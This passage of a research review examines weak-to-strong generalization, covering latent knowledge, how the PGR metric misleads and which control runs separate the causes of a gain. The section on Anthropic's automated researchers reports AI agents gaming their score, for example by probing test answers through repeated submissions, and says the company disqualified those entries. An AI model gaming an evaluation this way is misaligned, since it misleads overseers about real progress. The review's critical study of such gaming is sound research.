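On the questions they had trained on, the students were right 56% of the time where only the elicited model was right, compared with 72% on new questions. Where only the teacher was right, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 42% on new questions. The students had apparently memorized some of the teacher's answers, including wrong ones, without carrying them over to new questions. Goel and colleagues describe the students as falling back there on the answers they would have given before training.

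The link described earlier between low similarity and a large gain (a correlation of −0.85) comes partly from how gain is measured. Gain here is the student's improvement over its own starting point, and a student that starts far below its teacher tends to disagree with it more and has more room to improve. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation fell to −0.35. Similarity then explained about 12% of the remaining variation, compared with 72% of the total variation before the adjustment.

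These results come from teachers that were accurate enough to help. Goel and colleagues dropped three other weak models after some students lost accuracy during training, because those teachers were less accurate than the students had been at the start. As in chess, whether weak labels help depends on what the student can already do.

### Knowing the answer or having the right features

Latent knowledge can mean that the model already represents the correct answer, or only that it has features from which the answer is easy to learn. Burns and colleagues looked for the answer by training linear probes on the pretrained model's frozen features with correct labels. The probes reached an average accuracy of 72% on a subset of the NLP tasks. Finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%, so the features did not contain a complete solution in linear form.

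They next finetuned the model on weak labels, then trained a probe on correct ones. The probe reached 78% accuracy, closing 60% of the gap, and was noticeably more accurate than the finetuned student's own answers. Training on the weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the features, even though many of those labels were wrong.

This fits the idea that finetuning makes a latent concept more prominent. But most of the weak labels were presumably right, so they could also have taught the model something new about the task. Ketha and Ramaswamy saw a similar gap between inner layers and outputs in networks trained from random weights, so such a gap doesn't require pretraining. Because the final probe needed correct labels, a weak supervisor could not have achieved the 78% alone.

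Burns and colleagues used an image experiment to test whether a student can gain when its pretraining never included the answers. The teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet. The students were linear probes on the frozen features of two networks pretrained with DINO, which uses unlabeled images. AlexNet labeled 40,000 images for training, and the researchers tested the students on another 10,000.

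| Network supplying the features | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | Gain over AlexNet | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 41.5% |

DINO trains without labels, so it can't have learned which images are labeled "beagle" in ImageNet, but it could have learned which images look alike, and that may be enough to correct many of AlexNet's errors. With 1,000 classes, there are about 40 training images per class, and AlexNet labels about 23 of them correctly. If the wrong labels are spread over several other classes, the correct label is still the most common one among those 40 images, and a student whose features group them together can average the errors out.

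In that case, as with the movie reviews, the gain depends on both pretraining and averaging. Pretraining gives the student the groups, which is much less than knowing the answers, and the teacher supplies the class names. Training the same probes on features from a network with random weights would show how much the groups matter.

In their reward modeling experiments, Burns and colleagues also changed what the student knew before it trained on weak labels. They first finetuned some students to predict the text of the conversations and replies, both good and bad, without indicating which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling models got the same extra training. Combined with early stopping on correct labels, it brought PGR to between 30% and 40%.

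The weak labels were the same with and without this extra step, so the improvement is evidence that the student's knowledge matters. But some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have shown the student what a good reply looks like.

### Rewards that carry no information

If a model improves when its training signal contains no information about the right answers, the signal can't have taught it the task. Reinforcement learning makes this test possible because the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

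In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with several kinds of reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4, nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The incorrect and random rewards often failed with Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, so the gain depended on what each model had learned in pretraining.

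The researchers noticed that Qwen often reasons by writing computer code, without running it. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% during training, and these answers were more likely to be correct. The researchers attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the probability of an output. In their account, clipping makes training favor whatever the model already tends to do.

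Other researchers dispute how large the gain was and what the training elicited. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) argue that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, underestimated the models' accuracy before training. A model that scores badly because of an unsuitable prompt or answer format can appear to learn a lot from training that only fixes the format.

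In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspect that Qwen's training data included the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time. When the researchers generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the model's pretraining data, only accurate rewards consistently improved performance on them.

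These objections weaken the evidence that random rewards bring out general mathematical skill, but they don't suggest that the rewards taught Qwen any math. The rewards may have brought out reasoning skill, memorized answers or just a better way of formatting output. Whichever it was, Qwen had it before the random-reward training.

The same control doesn't transfer directly to ordinary weak-to-strong training, because under cross-entropy, random yes-or-no labels push the student toward predicting 50% on every question, whatever it knows. A student could therefore do badly after training on them and still have plenty of latent knowledge. Adding random flips to the teacher's labels doesn't solve this, because a student with enough data can average them out. The 5-shot prompts are closer to a useful control, since five labels can indicate what the task is but contain little information about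 how to do it.

### Models with known knowledge

We usually don't know exactly what a student knew before training. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) got around this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* by building models whose knowledge they could check. They finetuned language models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". When such a model gives a wrong answer to a "Bob" prompt, we know it could have given the right one.

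The researchers trained linear probes on the models' internal features in Alice's contexts and tested them in Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the ones used to train the probe. A model can therefore represent the correct answer internally while its output is systematically wrong.

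That makes it plausible that a student trained on a teacher's systematic errors still represents the right answers internally. But these probes were trained on correct labels, and the finetuning on Alice's examples may have made the knowledge unusually easy to find. Ordinary latent knowledge could be much harder to elicit.

Quirky models would also allow a clean weak-to-strong experiment. Researchers could make two copies of a pretrained model and train one on both Alice's and Bob's answers and the other only on Bob's. They could then finetune both on weak labels that contain some of Bob's errors. The pretrained model would have to be bad at the task, or the second copy could also produce the right answers. If the first copy improved much more than the second, the difference would have to come from the knowledge the researchers had added, since both copies can parse the questions equally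 well.

### Proofs that start from prior knowledge

A theoretical model can specify exactly what the student knows before it trains on weak labels. In Yao and colleagues' model, the correct answer depends only on the input's position along one hidden direction, and no linear or quadratic trend reveals this relationship. The inputs vary more along a second direction, which the student finds during "pretraining" by applying principal component analysis to unlabeled data. The closer this second direction is to the hidden one, the more the student already knows about the task.

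A student without pretraining starts in a random direction. With 1,000 dimensions, that direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with the correct one, so the two are nearly at right angles. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that, in the limit of many dimensions and with a number of examples proportional to the dimension, such a student learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels. Its strong ceiling is therefore no better than chance. The result shows that some tasks can't be learned from so few examples without a better starting direction. It doesn't cover a student that can learn the task from correct labels but has no other advantage over its teacher.

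With pretraining, the student can start close enough to the correct direction for training to keep it there. If its cosine with that direction is at least τ at the start, its expected squared distance from the correct direction after T steps is at most about

a(2 − 2τ) + (1 − a)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²), where a = (1 − δμ/d)^T

Here δ sets the step size, G bounds the noise in the updates, μ measures how strongly the loss pulls toward the correct direction, φ bounds the distortion from the teacher's errors, and d is the number of dimensions. As training goes on, the limit moves from its starting value to one set by noise and the teacher's errors.

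The theorem can guarantee a gain over the teacher only when the teacher lies outside the region where training is guaranteed to work. If the teacher's cosine is at least τ, which puts it inside that region, the paper's assumptions imply that its squared distance is at most φ²/μ². The limit on the student's distance is never below twice that amount. In the paper's examples, the region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the correct direction, though simulations suggest that training can work at about 50 degrees.

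In the simulations, the teacher had a cosine of 0.5 with the correct direction. Students that started at 0.7 or 0.9 after pretraining ended up ahead of the teacher, but they were already ahead before training on its labels. A student that started at 0.4 is more informative because it began behind the teacher and overtook it when the learning rate was suitable. It therefore benefited from both its prior knowledge and the teacher's labels. With very long training, the students that had overtaken the teacher slowly drifted back toward its level.

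In Awano and Suzuki's proof, the head start is the s-dimensional subspace mentioned earlier, which contains the task's key direction. If the teacher is accurate enough, the number of training steps the student needs to find that direction grows roughly as s^(3/2). A standard learner without this subspace needs roughly d^(p−1) examples, where d is the input dimension and p, at least 3, measures how hard that direction is to detect.

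The simulation used d = 1,024, s = 128 and p = 4. Ignoring constants, the two formulas give about 1,400 steps and a billion examples. Many of the student's units reached a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the correct direction within 10,000 steps. Ordinary finetuning on correct outputs had not succeeded after 20 million steps.

The comparison shows how much prior knowledge can speed up learning when the training method uses it. It doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the two students also trained differently. The weakly trained student drew nearly all its inputs from the relevant subspace and transformed the teacher's outputs before learning from them, while the ordinary student did neither.

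The proof also doesn't show that the student does the target task better than its teacher. The teacher's errors limit how accurate the student's direction is guaranteed to be. Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses the teacher because it learns the target task while keeping its knowledge of other tasks, which the specialized teacher lacks. On the target task alone, the student could have a PGR of zero and still satisfy the theorem. Awano and Suzuki don't analyze the training of the student's output layer, so they prove that the student finds the right feature but not that it gives the right answers.

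Prior knowledge may not be enough to stop a student from copying its teacher. In *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (2025), Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues assume that the correct behavior is a mixture of concepts the student already has from pretraining. They prove that plain finetuning can still make the student reproduce the teacher's systematic errors. They instead propose that the student use its own knowledge to improve the weak labels before training on them.

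## Scoring the gain and dividing it among its causes

Researchers usually judge a weak-to-strong method by its PGR, which depends on how well they trained the teacher and the ceiling model as well as on what the student learned. Even an accurate PGR measures only the size of the gain, so finding its causes requires additional runs.

### How PGR can mislead

PGR magnifies small errors in measured accuracy when the teacher is nearly as good as the ceiling. With a teacher at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, five more correct answers on a 1,000-question test raise the student's accuracy by half a point and PGR by 0.25.

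PGR varies less when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is wider. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student with an accuracy of 77.5% ± 0.9 points and a PGR of 0.42 ± 0.04. The ceiling was 89.8%, so the teacher must have been about 21 points below it. With a 2-point gap, the same variation in accuracy would have moved PGR by 0.45 in either direction.

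Errors in the other two accuracies matter too. If the measured accuracies of the student, teacher and ceiling are off by small amounts e_S, e_T and e_C, PGR is off by approximately

[e_S − (1 − PGR) × e_T − PGR × e_C] / (strong ceiling − teacher accuracy)

It helps to test the three models on the same questions, because the errors in their accuracies cancel if they are equal. If those questions happen to be easy, all three accuracies will be too high by similar amounts.

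Averaging PGR over datasets can also give a negative score to a student that improved overall. Suppose a student gains 10 points on a dataset with a 20-point gap and loses 2 points on one with a 2-point gap. Its PGRs are 0.5 and −1, which average −0.25, even though it gained a net 8 of the 22 points. Taking the median over many datasets, as Burns and colleagues did for the NLP tasks, limits the influence of extreme PGRs.

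Unequal tuning is harder to notice, because it shifts PGR even when every accuracy is exact. In this invented example, someone improves the training of one model at a time:

| Change | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Better teacher, same student accuracy | 74% | 80% | 90% | 0.375 |
| Better teacher, and the student improves with its labels | 74% | 82% | 90% | 0.50 |
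| Better student only | 70% | 82% | 90% | 0.60 |
| Better ceiling only | 70% | 80% | 94% | 0.42 |

If regularization raises the teacher from 70% to 74% and the student stays at 80%, then 4 points of the student's original 10-point gain only made up for poor teacher training. A badly trained ceiling model also makes the student look better, because it understates the gap.

Equal tuning means giving each model the same number of trials and the same kind of validation data. The settings can differ, since a learning rate that suits a large student may be wrong for a small teacher. Any extra training step should also go to all three models where possible. Burns and colleagues did this in one version of their reward modeling experiment, where they first trained both the teachers and the students to predict the text of the conversations, and PGR still improved.

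PGR can also be high because the student started far above its teacher, as in the earlier prompting example. In *Trust Functions*, a 1-billion-parameter teacher averaged 43.1% on five sets of multiple-choice questions. A 13-billion-parameter student from the same model family scored 73.8% before any finetuning, 74.7% after training on the teacher's labels and 81.2% after training on correct ones. Its PGR was 0.83, but would have been 0.81 without any training. The paper instead measures recovery from the student's starting score, which gives 0.12.

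### Correct labels used for validation

Researchers need labels to tune against. If those labels are correct, the student benefits from supervision that a weak supervisor couldn't have provided, as in the earlier case of using correct labels to decide when to stop training.

Researchers in weakly supervised learning faced this problem before weak-to-strong training existed. Their labels usually come from cheap sources such as keyword rules, and they have developed elaborate methods to handle the errors. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) suspected that much of these methods' success came from using correctly labeled validation data.

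They tested plain finetuning and four more elaborate methods on eight English datasets, for tasks such as classifying news topics and finding names in text. The student was always RoBERTa-base, a small pretrained language model. They chose the training settings, including the stopping point, in three ways: with correct validation labels, with weak ones, and at random with no validation data. Two of the methods require validation data. They ran each experiment five times.

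Every method beat the weak labels it trained on when its settings were chosen using correct validation labels. Choosing settings with weak validation labels worked no better than choosing them at random, and the methods then barely beat the weak labels.

The methods usually needed only about 30 correct labels per class, and more added little. But Zhu and colleagues found that training directly on those labels usually worked better. They compared this with COSINE, one of the best weakly supervised methods, which used the same correct labels only for validation. COSINE did better with fewer than five correct labels per class. With ten per class, LoRA finetuning on the correct labels beat it on three of the four text classification datasets. On the hardest dataset for direct training, it needed 400 correctly labeled sentences, about 0.3% of the number of weakly labeled sentences that COSINE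 used.

They also trained models on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones. Plain finetuning matched or beat the two elaborate methods they tested this way. With 50 correct labels per class, or 500 correctly labeled sentences for the name-finding tasks, adding the weak labels improved performance by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets, compared with training on the correct labels alone.

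Information theory may explain why validation uses correct labels inefficiently. Choosing one of 64 candidate models conveys at most six bits about the validation labels, because six yes-or-no answers can identify one of 64 options. A hundred yes-or-no labels can convey up to 100 bits if the student trains on them. But six bits can make a large difference if some candidates have learned the correct pattern and others have copied the teacher.

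The study also found that a well-chosen stopping point helped mainly when the model had enough pretraining for its early answers to be good. Zhu and colleagues compared the usual RoBERTa-base, pretrained on 100 billion words, with a model of the same architecture pretrained on 10 million words and a smaller one pretrained on 1 million. The two models with less pretraining fitted the weak labels faster than the correct ones and struggled to become more accurate than the weak labels at any point in training. The fully pretrained model at first matched the correct labels better than the weak ones, then drifted toward the weak ones. This supports the idea that regularization can work by protecting what a model already knows, though less pretraining also means less knowledge of language in general.

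*Stronger Than You Think* (2025) makes a similar comparison on more realistic tasks and is more favorable to weak supervision. It counts weak labels as useful only if a model that uses them does significantly better than one trained on the validation labels alone. The same standard would suit weak-to-strong training. If researchers use 200 correct labels to tune a student trained on weak labels, and it reaches 80% accuracy, they should also finetune the strong model on those 200 labels alone. If the finetuned model reaches 84%, the weak labels weren't worth using.

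Correct labels can also influence a method's design. Burns and colleagues report checking their students against correct labels many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the NLP tasks out of the process until the end. This influence matters more for the confidence loss, which they designed and tuned, than for plain finetuning.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

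Feedback from correct labels played a much larger part in the study that raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97. Wen and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a student's PGR on chat preferences. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR back each time.

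The best of the methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail reached 0.93:

| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Finds a direction inside the student that separates better replies from worse ones, then searches for weight changes that make its answers confident and consistent | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Relies on the student's original answer where a weak label looks unreliable | 0.78 |
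| Overlap density | Trains on the half of the weak labels that best fit the student's pretrained features | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains on the teacher's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Smooths the labels from which the student learns least | 0.62 |
| Best method tuned by hand | One of four earlier methods | 0.23 |

The 0.93 method relies heavily on the student itself. It looks for a direction in the student's internal features whose output reverses when the two replies swap places, as a real preference should. Because this search uses no labels, it can't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then gives more weight to the weak labels that agree with the student's internal answer.

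The method averages the answers of 16 separately trained students, which would reduce random variation whether or not the students had any latent knowledge. Unless the ceiling also averages 16 models, part of the PGR comes from this averaging, even though it looks like elicitation.

The MDL curriculum does not explicitly use the student's knowledge. It trains for two epochs on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. This may elicit knowledge, or it may just be a better way of training on noisy labels. Training a same-size student with the same curriculum would help distinguish the two. The score is also surprisingly high, because none of the hand-tuned methods exceeded 0.23, and one of them also trained on the teacher's confident labels. Such a large difference between two similar methods is a reason to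 repeat the runs on new data.

Wen and colleagues don't report results for a same-size student or one with random weights. Their most relevant control is a zero-shot baseline with a carefully optimized prompt. Most baselines had a PGR of only about 0.2, so if the student already had the knowledge, simple methods elicited little of it. The study shows that better training can recover far more of the gap, but it doesn't divide the improvement between elicitation and other causes.

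The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- They trained with many random seeds, kept the student with the best score and used it to train the next generation.
- They changed their answer to a single test question and resubmitted. If PGR went up, the new answer was correct. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about.
- On math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, and ignored the teacher.
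- On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model and used that model's success rate.

Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the company detected and disqualified entries like these. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned the test set into a validation set. Only a very strict limit, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours, would have stopped the cheating.

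Even without cheating, the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score would be about 0.13 above its true value. That bias is substantial but much too small to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

Results on other tasks are better evidence that the improvement was real. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to math and coding problems, adjusting only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, about double the result of the methods tuned by hand. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot answers, which were much weaker on code than on math. This is consistent with elicitation, since a method that draws on the student's knowledge should fail when the student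 has little of it.

The production test described earlier, on Claude Sonnet 4, found no significant improvement. Wen and colleagues identify the tested method as the EM posterior method, which had a PGR of 0.78, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' most effective. The test result therefore doesn't show that the method with a PGR of 0.97 would fail on a larger model.

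A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), used stricter scoring. Agents trained models to avoid problems such as deception and flattery, then submitted the models themselves instead of predictions, without ever seeing the test questions. The researchers used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then a separate audit to test the chosen method. A similar arrangement would make a weak-to-strong PGR much easier to trust, although it still wouldn't identify the source of the gain.

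### Controls for the source of a gain

*Trust Functions* uses controls to look for the source of a gain. In its chess experiments, 95.3% of the weak labels that passed the filter were correct, but the puzzles that passed were also easier than average. Students might have benefited from the correct labels or from the easier puzzles.

To separate the two, the researchers sampled puzzles with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the filtered ones, without selecting for correct labels. They describe this sample's share of correct labels as comparable to that of unfiltered data, though it may have been somewhat higher because a teacher usually makes fewer mistakes on easy puzzles. In another control, they kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones.

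The teacher was Qwen3-0.6B, with an accuracy of 6.9%, and each student trained on 50,000 puzzles. The table gives the students' accuracy.

| Student | Random puzzles, weak labels | Matched difficulty, weak labels | Filtered puzzles, weak labels | Filtered puzzles, correct labels | Random puzzles, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% | 35.3% | 36.3% |
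| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% | 36.2% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% | 43.6% | 39.9% |

Easier puzzles alone gave the smallest student 2.7 of the 3.3 points that filtering added. They gave the 4-billion-parameter student 2.7 of 8.4 points, and slightly lowered the scores of the two largest students. So the effect of difficulty depends on the student, and the result of a control run at one size may not hold at another.

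Replacing the remaining wrong labels lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points, even though it changed fewer than 5% of the labels. The paper attributes this to some of the teacher's "wrong" moves being good alternatives, and a chess engine did often rank them higher. When all the labels were correct, the largest student also did 3.7 points better when trained on filtered puzzles than on random ones. A better choice of examples can therefore raise accuracy above the strong ceiling used here.

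These controls explain the gain from filtering but not why the student beat its teacher without it. The largest student was already 31 points more accurate than its teacher when it trained on unfiltered labels, and filtering added another 6 points.

The paper also includes students the same size as their teachers, and they beat their teachers too. On the multiple-choice questions, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model rose from 43.1% to 49.0% after training on its own answers, and Qwen3-0.6B rose from 52.6% to 59.2%. But these teachers had not been finetuned. After training on correct labels, the same models reached 49.6% and 61.9%, so neither student would have beaten a well-trained version of its teacher. Part of the gain may have come from learning the format of the task.

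The chess teacher was finetuned, but on only 10,000 puzzles, and reached 6.9%. A student of the same size reached 10.6% when trained on 50,000 of the teacher's labels and 14.9% when trained on 50,000 correct labels. A gain from a same-size student is hard to interpret unless the teacher has had comparable training.

The filter depends on correct labels from other questions. For the multiple-choice tasks, the researchers trained it on the labeled questions of MMLU, a large general-knowledge test. They also used the number of questions the teacher answered correctly, up to 2,000, to decide how many examples each student trained on. All the methods used the same number of examples, so the comparison between them is fair. But by Zhu and colleagues' standard, it should also include a student finetuned directly on the questions used to train the filter.

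### A minimal set of runs

One experiment can combine the controls from the various lines of research. It starts with the usual three models, all tuned equally well, with no correct validation labels used to tune the student. The table lists the additional runs and compares each with the usual strong student.

| Run | If its accuracy is close to the usual student's | If its accuracy is clearly different |
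|---|---|---|
| Teacher with a tuned penalty and training length | The student mostly made up for poor teacher training | Poor teacher training doesn't explain the whole gain |
| Same-size student | The gain doesn't require a stronger model | Lower: part of the gain depends on something the stronger model has |
| Strong architecture with random weights | The gain doesn't require pretraining | Lower: pretraining matters, but perhaps only for reading the questions |
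| Strong student, hard labels | Soft labels contribute little | Lower: soft labels help |
| Strong student, smoothed hard labels | The teacher's varying confidence contributes little | Lower: the variation in confidence helps |
| Strong student, fixed training length, long enough to fit the weak labels | The gain doesn't depend on stopping early | Lower: short training helps, perhaps by protecting latent knowledge |
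| Strong student, correct labels with random flips at the teacher's accuracy | The teacher's errors do about as much harm as random ones | Higher: the teacher's systematic errors hold the student back |
| Strong model with zero-shot and few-shot prompts | The model could already do the task, and training added little | Lower: training brought out or taught something that the prompts didn't |

The model with random weights needs its own strong ceiling, as do the early pretraining checkpoints. After tuning the teacher, the researchers have to relabel the data and retrain the strong student. The few-shot prompts need two versions, one with weak labels and one with correct labels.

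The same-size student is probably the most useful addition because it takes little compute to train and, unlike the model with random weights, can process the language in the questions.

### An invented example

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose a well-tuned teacher is 70% accurate. A same-size student trained on its labels reaches 73%, the strong student reaches 80%, and the ceiling is 90%.

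The strong student gains 10 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, for a PGR of 0.50. The same-size student gains 3 of the 20 points, or 0.15. The remaining 0.35 of the strong student's PGR depends on using a stronger student.

The 0.15 is a rough estimate of the generic regularization effect. It may be too high because the same-size student was also pretrained, or too low if a larger network is better at averaging out errors regardless of what it learned in pretraining.

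The 0.35 reflects better features and greater capacity as well as latent knowledge of the answers. The prompting runs can help identify the latent knowledge, since a strong model that reaches 78% with a zero-shot prompt could clearly already do much of the task.

### Why the order matters

Dividing the gain this way assumes that the causes simply add up. To check, the researchers could train both students again without regularization, using hard labels and training until they fit them. Suppose the results are as follows:

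| | Same-size student | Strong student |
|---|---|---|
| Without regularization | 70% | 72% |
| With regularization | 73% | 80% |

Regularization adds 3 points to the same-size student and 8 to the strong one. The stronger model adds 2 points without regularization and 7 with it. How we divide the 10-point gain over the teacher's 70% therefore depends on which we add first. Regularization accounts for 3 points if we add it first and 8 if we add it second, and the stronger model accounts for the rest.

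Both calculations are correct. Five of the ten points appear only when a stronger model and regularization are present together, and the order in which we add them determines which one those points are attributed to. We would expect this interaction if regularization works partly by protecting latent knowledge. The definition of the generic regularization effect puts regularization first, so the effect here is 3 points.

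One could also average each cause's contribution over the possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. This credits regularization with 5.5 points and the stronger model with 4.5. But the average doesn't show that half of the gain appears only when both are present, so it's better to report all four accuracies.

The chess results show the same problem in real data. For the largest student, going from random puzzles with weak labels to filtered puzzles with correct labels raised accuracy from 38.1% to 43.6%, or 5.5 points. Changing the difficulty first lowers accuracy by 2.2 points, and the remaining changes then add 7.7. Correcting the labels first adds 1.8 points, and changing the puzzles then adds 3.7. Easier puzzles seem harmful in one order and helpful in the other. (The comparison isn't exact, because the filtered puzzles may differ from the difficulty-matched ones in ways that the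 ratings don't capture.)

Testing every combination of three causes, each either present or absent, takes eight runs, and five causes take 32, before any repetition. A sensible compromise is to test all combinations of the two or three causes most likely to interact, such as student strength, training length and soft labels, and to vary the others one at a time.

### Accuracy on the teacher's errors

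Two students with the same PGR can have very different relationships to their teacher. Suppose the teacher is 70% accurate and both students are 80% accurate:

| | Teacher's correct answers kept | Teacher's errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious student | 98% | 38% | 80% |
| Independent student | 90% | 57% | 80% |

The cautious student changes few of the teacher's answers, and nearly all its changes are improvements. The independent student corrects many more errors but also gets wrong a tenth of the questions the teacher got right. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so researchers should report accuracy separately for the questions the teacher got wrong and the ones it got right.

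They should do the same for the same-size student. If it corrects 20% of the teacher's errors and the strong student corrects 57%, the errors that only the strong student corrects are the best place to look for latent knowledge. Some corrections will happen by chance. On a yes-or-no task, random changes at the 11% rate that Goel and colleagues found would correct 11% of the teacher's errors.

These rates are noisier than overall accuracy because they are based on fewer questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, a 70% accurate teacher makes 300 errors. A correction rate of 40% then has a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 1.3 points for an overall accuracy of 80%.

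Random variation in training adds more uncertainty. If each student's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, the difference between two students has a standard error of 1.4 points with one run each. Five runs each reduce it to 0.6 points, enough to distinguish a 3-point gain from chance fairly reliably. Some of those runs should include retraining the teacher, because if a single teacher happens to be unusually bad, every student trained on its labels can seem to gain more than it normally would.
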